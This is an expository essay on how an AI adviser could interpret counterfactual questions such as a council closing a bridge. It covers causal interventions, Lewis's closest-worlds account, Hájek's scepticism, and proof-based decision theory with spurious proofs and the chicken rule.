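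Setting the councillors' belief that the bridge is weak gives the most natural story, but it has side effects. Councillors who believe one bridge is weak may order inspections of all the others. The adviser also has to say what convinced them. If it goes one step further back and sets the piers themselves to weak, the chance of failure rises to 13%, and the adviser is again describing a weak bridge instead of a closure.

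Other people's reactions depend on a similar choice. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions that happen before people settle on their policies, meaning their rules for how to act, from interventions that happen afterwards. People can adapt only to the first kind. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that after the second kind they keep to their policies even if these have stopped being rational, so the bus company would keep sending buses to a closed bridge. A council asking about a public plan normally wants to assume that the bus company and the drivers can adapt. For itself it wants something in between, where it sticks to the plan but has believable reasons to. The do-operator can represent any of these versions, but the adviser has to choose one.

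### Two copies of one program

Intervention also cuts links that do not run from one action to the other. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each must cooperate or defect, without communicating, and each knows that the other is identical. The first number in each cell is the first program's payoff:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
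| --- | --- | --- |
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither program's action causes the other's, so intervening on the first program's action doesn't change the second's. If the second cooperates with probability p, the first program gets 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p by cooperating and 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1 by defecting, so defecting is better by 1 whatever p is.

Suppose both programs defect, and someone asks an adviser what would happen if the first one cooperated. The adviser changes the first program's action, keeps the second's fixed, and answers that the first program would get 0. But this would require two copies of one program to give different outputs in the same situation, which is impossible. Either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each, so critics of causal reasoning conclude that the program should cooperate.

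Soares and Fallenstein add that the copies need not be perfect. If the second program matches the first 90% of the time, the first program's average payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if it cooperates and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 if it defects. By this reasoning, cooperation is better whenever the chance of a match is above 75%.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, trace the disagreement to two meanings of changing what a program does. On the physical reading, somebody alters the program on one machine, and the twin is unaffected. On the logical reading, the same source code would behave differently wherever it runs, so the twin changes too. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes the difference as intervening on a physical fact about how the agent's body behaves or on a logical fact about how its decision function behaves.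 The logical reading keeps the link between the copies, but MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to discover logical effects by observation and experiment.

Many decision theorists think the physical reading is correct and that a program should defect against its own copy. They argue that by the time the first program acts, it can't affect what the second one does. The two actions match because they have a common cause, the source code, just as smoking and cancer go together in the Smoking Lesion because of the lesion. Someone who cooperates in order to have a cooperative twin is again choosing an action for what it indicates rather than what it causes. Pairs of cooperators do earn more than pairs of defectors, but a causal theorist can answer that this is because cooperators face cooperative opponents, and that any one of them would have got 3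 by defecting.

Part of this dispute is again about which node to intervene on. If a technician can alter one machine after the copying, the other program stays the same, and Soares and Fallenstein agree that the technician should make the altered program defect. If a programmer is writing the code before anyone copies it, an ordinary intervention on the source code changes both programs, and each earns 2 if they cooperate. The causal theorist accepts both answers, so the remaining dispute is about the program's own choice when nobody is tampering with it. A human who asks about the programs can usually say which of these changes they have in mind, so an adviser can often answer without settling that dispute.

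### Several cities with one adviser

Different people may act alike because they take the same advice. Suppose four towns on one river each have an ageing bridge, and their councils all ask the same AI what would happen if they closed their bridge in the spring. If one town closes its bridge, drivers lose ten minutes by using the next one. If all four do, the nearest open crossing is an hour away. An AI that intervenes on one council's decision and assumes the other bridges stay open will tell each council to expect a ten-minute delay. All four may then close their bridges, and every driver will lose an hour.

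Here an ordinary cause, the AI's advice, links the councils, so a causal model can include it. Setting the advice to "close" changes the outcome in all four towns, while setting one council's vote changes it only in that town. The right supposition depends on why the council would act. If it would close the bridge because the AI recommended it, the adviser should expect the other towns to do the same. If it would close the bridge because a lorry had just hit it, the adviser can infer little about the other towns.

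The causal theorist can fairly defend holding the other towns fixed, because one council's vote does not control the other three. Holding them fixed means assuming they do what they will actually do, which may differ from what they are doing now. If the others are going to close their bridges, the right figure for the fourth town is an hour, and that town should wait until the autumn. To give that answer, the adviser has to predict what the other three councils will do, and those councils are also waiting for its advice.

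## Closest worlds and what the asker means

On the closest-worlds account, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where its antecedent holds. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the account around 1970. Hájek notes in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that philosophers agree on it to an unusual extent.

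Stalnaker assumed that one world is always the most similar to the actual one, while Lewis allowed ties. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, both might have been French or both Italian, and neither world seems closer. On Lewis's account, it is then false that both would have been French and false that both would have been Italian. If closing the bridge on a Monday and closing it on a Tuesday are equally close to what happened, an adviser that follows Lewis can assert only what would happen in either case.

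### Why similarity needs rules

Suppose the council voted to leave the bridge open, and somebody asks what would have happened if the council had closed it. By everyday standards, the most similar world is probably one where the council closed the bridge at nine and reopened it by noon. The traffic, the budget and the piers would be nearly as they are now. An adviser using this kind of similarity would predict that almost any plan would change almost nothing.

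The philosopher Kit Fine raised this problem for Lewis in 1975. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a fault stops the signal is much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) that we should start from the counterfactuals we are confident about and work out which kind of similarity would make them true, rather than rely on offhand judgments of similarity.

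Lewis assumes that the laws of nature are deterministic and that the button works, and compares several worlds in which Nixon presses it. In one, history matches ours exactly until just before the press, when a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain. Lewis calls this a small miracle because it breaks our laws in one tiny place. Events then follow the laws, and the war happens. This world must be the closest to ours if Fine's sentence is true.

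Its rivals must therefore count as further away. A world that never breaks the laws would have to differ from ours throughout the past. A world where another small miracle stops the signal avoids the war, but it never matches ours exactly again, because Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and he remembers pressing it. Removing every such trace would take a huge miracle in many places at once. Lewis concludes that similarity follows these priorities, from most to least important:

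1. Avoid large and widespread violations of the laws.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches ours exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

If the council rejected the closure by six votes to five, the closest world where it passes matches ours until just before the show of hands. A few extra neurons then fire in one councillor's brain, a small miracle that changes the deciding vote. The piers are in the same condition as in our world, the engineers have written the same report, and no further miracle reopens the bridge.

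The rules are less clear if the vote was nine to two, because four councillors then have to change sides. Small miracles could occur in four brains at once, or a single miracle the day before could worry one councillor, who then persuades three others. The earlier miracle loses a day of exact match with the actual world, but it is debatable whether four simultaneous miracles count as widespread. The choice matters for a plan that needs many votes, because only persuasion gives councillors a reason to keep supporting it.

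### Reasoning backwards from the act

Lewis illustrates a different way of supposing with a story about Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel. So if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls this backtracking, because we reason from an act back to what must have caused it.

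Lewis thinks backtracking is legitimate in some conversations, and that phrases like "would have to have been" often signal it. Ordinarily, we keep the past as it was and assume that Jim somehow overcame his pride. Lewis agrees with the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that unlimited backtracking would make counterfactuals useless, since we know too little to work out how the whole past would have differed.

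For the bridge, backtracking produces the thought that the engineers would have to have found cracks. On the failure rates used so far, the three ways of imagining the closure give these answers:

| How the adviser imagines the closure | What it assumes about the bridge | Chance of failure in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday similarity | Like other bridges left open, and still not repaired | 3.0% |
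| Lewis's usual rules | Like other bridges left open, but repaired | 1.2% |
| Backtracking | Like other bridges that councils close, and repaired | 8.4% |

Lewis's usual rules give the same answer here as intervention, and backtracking gives the same answer as conditioning. The council needs the 1.2% figure to judge whether its vote was a mistake.

Lewis hoped that the four priorities would forbid most backtracking without a separate rule against it. Elga, in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, argues that they fail in many ordinary cases because of how irreversible physical processes behave. Lewis had also considered a definition with the ban built in. It keeps the actual past until shortly before the supposed event, allows a short transition, makes no more changes than necessary, and lets the laws determine what follows. The transition gives a match lying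 a foot from the box, for example, time to reach it before being struck. Lewis rejected this definition as a general theory because it can't handle "if kangaroos had no tails", which isn't about any particular time, and because it rules out time travel. Neither problem matters much for a plan with a date, so an adviser could use the definition even if Elga is right.

### Keeping the laws instead

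In a deterministic world, a different vote requires either a different past or a broken law. Lewis accepts the broken law. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, objects to this and would keep the laws and let the past differ slightly.

Dorr grants that a good theory must respect our habit of relying on history. When we say that if John had forgotten breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months, we take his earlier breakfasts for granted. But we do not rely on the exact position of every molecule in his kitchen, so the past can differ slightly as long as the facts people normally reason with stay the same.

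Lewis doubted that two lawful worlds could stay nearly alike for long, because small differences grow. Dorr answers that in our best deterministic theories, a world can stay as close to ours as we like for any finite time if it starts close enough. If differences grow tenfold every day, a world that starts within 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ millimetres of ours will stay within a millimetre of it for a thousand days, and classical physics allows differences that small. Rapid growth even helps Dorr's case, because worlds that have been almost identical until now can diverge within seconds into many different futures, very probably including one where an extra hand goes up.

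In Dorr's version, the closed bridge therefore has the same cracks, reports and budget as in Lewis's. But atoms have always been in very slightly different places, and the difference affects a councillor's neurons just in time for the vote. The council gets the same answer, 1.2%, on both versions, so the adviser doesn't have to choose between them. It still needs to know which facts about the past people are relying on, and it can't work that out from physics.

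### When nothing settles what would happen

The main argument of Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* begins with a coin that nobody ever tosses. Hájek argues that if the toss would be a matter of chance, it is false that the coin would have landed heads, because nothing settles how it would have landed. The same holds if the coin is heavily biased towards heads, as long as tails is possible. According to quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that someone who jumps will not come down. Hájek therefore concludes that "if I jumped, I would come down" is false too, along with most of the counterfactuals that people use.

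A very high chance that something would happen is not enough for us to say that it would. Hájek imagines a coin with a 0.999999 chance of heads and 100 million tosses. If a high chance were enough, we could say of each toss that it would land heads, and so that all of them would. But the chance of all heads is only about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so by the same standard we would also have to say that they would not all land heads. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same contradiction arises with more tosses.

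The problem appears much sooner with bridges. A sound bridge has a 99% chance of surviving ten years after repair. An adviser that tells each of 100 councils "your bridge would stand" is claiming that all 100 would stand. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Vagueness leaves outcomes open even in a deterministic world. Hájek quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's point that "if you had tossed the coin" doesn't specify exactly how you tossed it, so no law determines how it would land. Choosing the most similar world can fill in the missing details in absurd ways. If worlds are closer when people's heights are closer to their real ones, then if someone shorter than seven feet had been at least seven feet tall, they would have been exactly seven feet tall. Likewise, a council that asks about closing its bridge for at least a month would get an answer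 about a closure of exactly one month, because that changes the actual world least.

The closest worlds may also leave out some of a plan's options. Nearly everyone Hájek asked rejected "if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy". But if Rome is the more likely destination, the closest worlds may all be ones where we are in Rome, which would make the sentence true. If a council asks about "closing the bridge or banning lorries", an adviser that examines only the closest worlds may consider only the lorry ban.

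The main reply to Hájek is that context limits which possibilities count. In Karen Lewis's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, speakers in ordinary conversation set quantum accidents aside as irrelevant. *Levelling counterfactual scepticism* (Sandgren and Steele 2020) bases another reply on the argument that science has many domains of inquiry, each with its own entities and regularities. Critics object that the small chances of quantum accidents remain even when nobody mentions them. Hájek allows that we may properly assert most everyday counterfactuals, but maintains that they are false.

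The reply from context works best for remote possibilities, such as people floating away, and helps little with the bridge. A repaired weak bridge has a 10% chance of failing, which no council would dismiss as irrelevant. The adviser should report the chance, as in "if you closed the bridge, it would have a 2.8% chance of failing within ten years." Hájek's argument doesn't undermine such statements, since it relies on them, and Hájek would replace similarity with conditional chances altogether.

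Shaffer (2008), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, argues that there is no known coherent way to assign probabilities to statements of the form "if I did this, that would happen". An adviser can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the probability of failure in the supposed situation rather than the probability that the whole "if" sentence is true.

A distribution is less useful when the council itself will decide the missing detail. Suppose a March closure would delay each driver by 40 minutes and an August closure by 10. An adviser that gives the two months equal weight reports an average of 25 minutes, which is wrong for both months and doesn't show the council that August is the better option. The adviser should say that the delay depends on the month.

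### Four readings for an AI

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, applies these ideas to machines in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*. In his example, a man called RM is on trial for killing Tybalt C. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge tells the jurors to disregard this and to act as if RM had not been in the brawl. To obey, a juror has to imagine a world where RM wasn't in the brawl, and Armstrong describes four ways to do so.

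On the causal reading, the juror cuts the brawl off from its causes and sets it to "did not happen". But the juror still remembers what the journalist and the judge said, and has to explain why they said it. The best remaining explanation may be a conspiracy against RM. Conspirators would have no need to frame RM if he were guilty, so the juror takes the conspiracy as evidence of his innocence and acquits.

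The evidential reading cuts no links, so the juror must also explain evidence about what led to the brawl. Suppose RM has the Montague gang's tattoo, and every member of that gang took part. The juror may have to explain the tattoo by imagining a mad tattooist who marks people in their sleep.

On the closest-world reading, the juror may assume things that contradict what they observed. They imagine a trial in which nobody mentioned a brawl and RM has no tattoo, and weigh the remaining evidence as usual. Armstrong notes that this requires some measure of distance between worlds.

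The closest-model reading is for jurors who know too much to imagine the counterfactual easily. A close friend of RM who watched the brawl would have to erase years of memories to imagine that the brawl never happened. Armstrong suggests that the friend should instead reason like an ordinary juror judging an ordinary defendant. Experts have the same trouble. Most people can easily suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, but a palaeontologist would have to set aside a career's worth of evidence that it was 66 million.

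Whether the juror infers a conspiracy depends on the order of the steps. In Pearl's three-step method, the juror would first learn from the remarks, then remove the brawl, and then let the remarks change too, leaving nothing strange to explain. But if RM joined the brawl because of a violent character, the juror would infer that character in the first step and still believe in it after removing the brawl. The judge gave the instruction to prevent that inference.

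The same choices arise when an adviser has read the minutes of the meeting where the council refused to close the bridge. If it supposes that the bridge was closed but holds the minutes fixed, it may infer that somebody forged them. It should let the minutes change and keep what it has learned about the piers. A juror, by contrast, has to disregard true and relevant information because the trial must be fair. Armstrong concludes that the reason for asking can matter more than the literal supposition. A commenter on the post replies that most of the difficulty is getting a program to find the model that common sense would choose.

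### What people leave unsaid

Some of what speakers hold fixed is fairly predictable. They keep earlier history, as in the breakfast example. They also tend to keep later events that the supposed act wouldn't have affected. In an example from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, you decline to bet on heads, the coin lands heads, and a friend says you would have won if you had bet. The friend assumes the coin would have landed the same way. Similarly, if a flood blocked the other crossing in May, people will say that closing the old bridge in April would have cut off the town. They keep the flood because the council's vote wouldn't have affected the weather. Lewis's ranking has trouble with such cases because it gives approximate similarity little or no weight, and Lewis admitted he didn't know why such similarity seems to matter in some cases but not others.

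Listeners also fill in how the act happens. Lassiter (2025), in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, argues that when a supposition could come true in several ways, we prefer the ways that general causal knowledge makes more likely. "If the council closed the bridge" brings to mind barriers and signs rather than explosives. An adviser can safely assume the most likely method of closure. But if it also assumed the council's most likely reason for closing the bridge, it would again assume that the piers were cracked.

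People who ask about a plan usually also assume that those carrying it out understand it and are doing it intentionally, so evidence from towns that banned cars after someone deceived the public doesn't answer their question.

Adding one detail can change an answer. If the council closed the bridge, drivers would lose ten minutes. If it closed the bridge during the harvest, they would lose an hour, and if it also ran a ferry, they would lose ten minutes again. All three statements can be true together because each concerns different closest worlds. Their order also matters. The linguist Irene Heim observed that the general statement sounds wrong once someone has mentioned the exception. After an adviser mentions the harvest, the council may no longer accept "drivers would lose ten minutes" without asking when.

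*Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes experiments on how people build these alternatives. In each of 18 animated clips, ball A hits ball B near a gate. One group judged whether A caused what happened to B, such as B going through the gate. Another group judged whether the outcome would have been different without A. The two groups' average answers had a correlation of 0.96. In other pairs of clips, the balls moved and collided identically, but an obstacle changed where B would have gone without A. People's causal judgments differed sharply within these pairs, so they can't have been judging only the collision they saw.

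The researchers also tracked eye movements before the collision. When people had to answer a causal or a counterfactual question, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements (24% and 27% in the two conditions) ended near the path B would have taken without A. When they only had to judge how accurately B went through the gate or how clearly it missed, 8% did.

Gerstenberg's computer model removes ball A, keeps everything else the same, and runs the scene forward many times with small random changes to B's motion. If B misses the gate in three runs out of four, the model assigns a 75% probability that A caused B to go in. This is close to Lewis's usual rules, except that it gives a distribution of outcomes instead of a single one. The people who answered the causal question made the right comparison even though no one told them to imagine A's absence, which suggests that people readily agree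 on a supposition when a scene has an obvious one.

Scenes with human-like agents are harder. In one set of animations, a red figure tries to reach a star in time while a blue figure moves blocks to help or hinder it. People held blue less responsible for red's success if red could have got there anyway, but they also cared about what blue intended. Gerstenberg points out that one could compare what happened with a scene where blue is absent, has a different intention, or is replaced by somebody else. A question about a council has at least as many versions, and the ball experiments give little guidance on choosing among them.

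People's reasons for imagining alternatives also differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Ruth Byrne presents experiments in which people who used certain counterfactual thoughts about an event to form plans did better in similar situations later. People who dwelt on how things could have been worse, or who didn't think about alternatives at all, persisted less and did not improve. An adviser to a council reviewing a botched closure should therefore look for changes the council could make next time, even if "what if it had rained all month?" is an equally good counterfactual.

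### Guessing, giving several answers, or asking

Suppose the council asks the adviser what would happen if it closed the bridge, but doesn't say whether pedestrians could still cross. The adviser thinks there is an 80% chance that the council means to stop only cars. If it stops pedestrians too, 300 pupils will need a bus to school.

If the adviser picks the most likely reading without saying so, it answers the wrong question one time in five. The council might then not learn about the 300 pupils until the first day of term. Listeners guess all the time, and guessing is harmless when the other readings would lead to the same decision. It is also much safer if the adviser states its assumption, because the council can then correct it.

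Answering under both readings takes only one more sentence, and it protects the council if the adviser would have guessed wrong about which one it meant. But five unsettled details with two options each give 32 versions of the plan, and nobody will read 32 forecasts. The adviser has to work out which details change the result and report only those.

The adviser can settle the matter with one question if the council has already decided about pedestrians. Asking works less well if the council hasn't thought about them, or if another body will decide. Too many questions would also make the adviser tiresome to use, and few councillors could say whether they wanted a backtracking counterfactual. But councillors could say whether they are deciding about the closure or only want a forecast, and if nobody has voted yet, that determines whether the answer is 2.8% or 8.4%.

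A sensible adviser would combine the three. Before replying, it can work out the results under each plausible reading of the question. If the results all favour the same decision, it can give one answer and state its main assumption. If they favour different decisions and the council can say which reading it means, the adviser should ask. If the council can't say yet, the adviser should give it the few answers that differ, each with the detail that accounts for the difference.

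## When the actor is a program the adviser can predict

Suppose the council lets traffic-control software decide when to close the bridge, and asks the adviser what would happen if the software closed it tonight. The adviser can read the software's code. If the code always gives the same output for the same input, and the adviser knows tonight's input, the adviser can run a copy and see that the software will leave the bridge open. To answer the council, the adviser then has to suppose that a fixed calculation has a different result.

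Decision theorists have studied this kind of supposition using Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. PA can prove facts about programs because numbers can encode a program and every step of its run. If a program finishes, the record of its run amounts to a proof of its output. Numbers can also encode proofs, as Levine explains in *Math for AI safety* (2026), so PA can prove facts about what it can prove.

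In PA, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. For a program that models the town, suppose PA has proved that the software leaves the bridge open. If we then assume that the software closes the bridge, "the software closes the bridge or the river runs dry" is true because its first half is. But PA has already proved that the first half is false, so the river must run dry. PA therefore proves "if the software closes the bridge, the river runs dry", and the same steps prove "if the software closes the bridge, the river floods". Logicians call this the principle of explosion, because a contradiction implies everything.

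### Searching for the best action

For an adviser, proof has a large advantage over intervention, which requires someone to draw a causal model with a node for the action. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a program describing the world already contains the actor. A proof about what follows from the actor's output accounts for every occurrence of the actor, including any copies.

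Soares's procedure for judging any actor from outside, GlobalUDT, is built on this idea. It takes a description of the world, E, and a description of the actor, A, and works as follows:

1. Go through the possible outcomes, from best to worst.
2. For each outcome o, go through the actions open to the actor.
3. For each action a, check whether PA proves "A() = a implies E() = o". In words, if the actor's program returns this action, the world's program returns this outcome.
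4. Recommend the first action that passes. If none ever does, recommend a default action.

No real computer can carry out the third step in full, because no program can always tell whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein assume a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can. They think this is forgivable because they are defining the best action, and nobody needs to run the definition.

The trouble appears with the actor that always plays Low, in a world where the payoff is 3 for Hi, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. The search begins with the outcome 3. If it tries Med first, it checks whether PA proves that playing Med implies a payoff of 3. PA can prove, from the actor's single line of code, that the actor does not play Med. By explosion, playing Med then implies a payoff of 3, so the search stops and recommends Med, even though the payoff for Med is 2.

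If the search tries Hi first, it recommends Hi, which happens to be right. One can also prove that Hi yields 3 directly from the payoff list, without using any facts about the actor. But the search accepts any valid proof, so its recommendation is no evidence that Hi is good. If we added a fourth option that blows up the bridge and has a payoff of 0, PA could also prove that the actor doesn't choose it, and the search would recommend it if it came first. Low is the only option the search can't wrongly recommend, because the actor does play Low and PA would have to prove a falsehood to connect it with 3.

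Most people would say that the program should have played Hi, probably because they are imagining a different program in its place. Soares doubts that the question of what this same program should have played has a meaningful answer, at least without a better account of what an agent is. *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes a definition that returns an error in this case instead of an action.

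### An actor that runs the same search

The search does much better when the actor is an updateless agent that applies this same search to itself. Assume that PA proves only true statements, and suppose it could prove that the agent does not take Med. PA would then also prove that Med leads to the best outcome, so the search would stop while still considering that outcome, either at Med or at an action it had tried earlier.

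If it stopped at Med, the agent would take Med, and PA would have proved something false. If it stopped at an earlier action, the agent would take that action and get the best outcome, because PA has proved that the action leads to it. In the remaining case, PA cannot rule out any action, so none of the proofs the search finds depends on explosion. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent gets the best outcome that PA can prove attainable.

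This works only because PA cannot prove what the agent will do. According to *A different angle on UDT*, predicting the agent requires knowing that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. An adviser that reasons in ZFC, the much stronger set theory that serves as a standard foundation for mathematics, can prove that PA is consistent. It can therefore work out what the PA-based agent will do, prove that the agent won't take any other action, and recommend a bad action.

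So the agent can safely use the search on itself, while an outside adviser with more mathematical knowledge gets worse results from the same search. This is awkward for a method of giving advice, since people normally consult an adviser because it knows more than they do.

### Five and ten

An agent can also go wrong about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant describe, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The world's program pays 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent knows both programs. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of this form:

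"If I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y."

If the program finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the five, even though one would expect it to find no such proof.

The explanation uses Löb's theorem, which concerns statements that would be true if PA could prove them. If PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA can prove P itself. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

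1. Suppose PA can prove P.
2. The agent eventually finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the five.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the ten, so the other half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can carry out all of this reasoning.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

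Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the ten because it can prove that taking it would yield nothing, and it can prove this because it rejects the ten. More thinking doesn't help, because the proof is valid and the agent's behaviour makes the conclusion true.

Löb's theorem can make good behaviour self-fulfilling in the same way. Levine describes FairBot, a program that cooperates with an opponent if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, each can prove by Löb's theorem that the other cooperates, so both do, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Researchers have since checked cooperation proofs of this kind by computer in the Lean language.

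The five-and-ten agent looks rigged because it takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. Another agent could search for any proofs about what its actions lead to, shortest first, and take the action with the better outcome. It would take the ten in this simple world, where the genuine proofs are very short, but it might not in a world that is harder to work out. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* adds a long calculation to the branch of the world's program that pays 10. The genuine proof has to include that calculation, so it gets longer, while the spurious proof doesn't involve that branch and stays about the same length.

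In that post's main example, a program that is something like an adviser searches for a proof and hands it to the agent. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, takes the action the proof shows to be best. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The program looks for a proof that action 1 leads to 5 and that every other action leads to 5 or less. If it finds one, the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true because the agent takes no other action. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so the agent ends up with 5 instead of 10. An actor therefore can't protect itself from bad advice merely by demanding valid proofs.

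A little doubt about the situation doesn't remove the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95%.

### Doing whatever you prove you will not do

The best-known remedy came from Vladimir Nesov. Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. Researchers call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Vladimir Slepnev, 2011) shows how the rule blocks spurious proofs.

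In the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove from the world's code alone that taking the ten leads to 10. If PA could also prove that taking the ten leads to 0, it could prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, since the payoff can't be both. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the ten, so PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA proves only truths, then it can't prove that taking the ten leads to 0. The agent finds only the correct payoffs, 5 and 10, and takes the ten.

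*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) connects this rule with the order in which an agent looks for proofs. Its agents try the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order that they know. For each action, they keep the first payoff that PA proves to follow from it, then they take the action with the highest kept payoff. An agent takes the five if it tries 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five, but it takes the ten if it tries 10 first for both.

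Benson-Tilsen proves that the only search order that guarantees these agents the best result starts, for each action, with a payoff at least as high as any possible. If the agent could refute an action, that action would then look as good as possible, and the agent would take an action for which PA had proved an unbeatable payoff. An undeserved zero can therefore never deter it from taking the ten. GlobalUDT has the same protection when it judges itself, because it starts with the best outcome.

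Benson-Tilsen calls the rule not wholly satisfactory, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself, and it's unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule also fits poorly with probabilities, because an agent that immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability zero might raise that probability only to something infinitely small.

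*two issues with playing chicken with the universe* argues that facts correlated with a choice can lead to contradictions, even if nobody has first proved what the choice will be. Imagine an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it, and never at any other time. A brain scan shows that it will picture 5. If we suppose that it chooses 10, then it must have pictured 10 and not 5. This contradicts the scan, and anything follows from a contradiction.

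This objection fails against an agent with a halting oracle. The scan and the agent's habit together imply that it will not choose 10, and the oracle would detect that this is provable, which triggers the chicken rule. The objection is stronger against any prover that could exist. Garrabrant makes a similar point in the comments under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018). A limited prover might fail to prove "I take 5" and yet prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which would be enough to start the bad argument.

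The chicken rule can help an outside adviser only if it is in the actor's code. The program that always plays Low doesn't have it, and neither does ordinary traffic software. Even an actor that follows the rule looks for proofs only in its own formal system, so an adviser with a stronger system can still predict what the actor will do and prove that it won't take its other options.

The adviser might instead try to separate genuine proofs from spurious ones. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested rejecting an implication if the easiest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part. Another replied that adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer could defeat this test. The first commenter also suggested accepting a proof that doesn't use the actor's code. That gives the right answer for the program that always plays Low, since the payoff list alone shows that Hi yields 3. Someone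 replied that the world's code may not be neatly divided into the actor and everything else.

### Which copy changes?

A comment under *A different angle on UDT* shows what can happen without that division. In this variant, one copy of the program that always returns Low is the actor. A second copy helps write the payoff list, which gives 3 for Hi, 2 for Med, and then 1 for whatever the second copy returns. If two entries are for the same action, the later one replaces the earlier one. What would the actor have earned if "the program that always returns Low" had returned Hi?

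| Which copy returns Hi | Payoff list | Actor plays | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the list's copy | Hi 1, Med 2, no entry for Low | Low | No payoff |
| Only the actor | Hi 3, Med 2, Low 1 | Hi | 3 |
| Both | Hi 1, Med 2, no entry for Low | Hi | 1 |

The commenter would like a theory of logical causes to produce all three answers, depending on the question. The same issue arises with the two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma and can arise with ordinary software. Suppose the bus company runs its own copy of the council's traffic program to plan its timetable. If only the council's copy closes the bridge, buses arrive at the barriers. If only the bus company's copy does, buses take a detour even though the bridge is open. If both do, the bridge is closed and buses take the detour.

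As in that dilemma, the asker can usually say which change they mean. But the adviser must know the second copy exists before it can ask, and it won't learn that from a proof that never mentions the bus company.

### From programs to people

An adviser can't run a councillor's code, so it has only statistical knowledge of the councillor. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) describes one way to predict individuals. The researchers gave a language model a written profile of each participant and compared the model's answers on 17 tasks with that person's own. The participants had done the same tasks before, so the researchers could also check how consistently people answer. Even accurate predictions from such a model don't prove what a person will do next, so the adviser can suppose that the person does something else without contradiction.

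But the advice can get worse long before the adviser is certain. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that part of the bridge collapses next month and forces a closure. Otherwise, the bridge closes only if the council votes for it. As the adviser learns more about the councillors, it becomes surer that they won't vote to close it.

| Chance that the council votes to close | Chance that "if the bridge closes, the river runs dry" is true as a logical implication | Share of closures that follow a collapse |
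| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 79.9% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99.89% | 91% |

The middle column assumes that the river never runs dry, so the implication is true exactly when the bridge stays open. The implication's probability rises towards 100% as the bridge becomes more likely to stay open, and this would happen for any consequence, however absurd. An adviser that judged plans by the probability of such implications would gradually approach explosion, even without proving anything about the council. Conditional probability avoids this because the river runs dry in 0% of closures in every row.

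The last column shows the familiar problem with conditioning. At 20%, nearly all closures follow an ordinary vote, but at 0.01% most follow a collapse. The plan is the same in both cases, and only the adviser's ability to predict the council has changed. Intervening on the vote gives the same answer in every row. The adviser can therefore use what it knows about the councillors to forecast their vote, and ignore that forecast when estimating what a closure would do.

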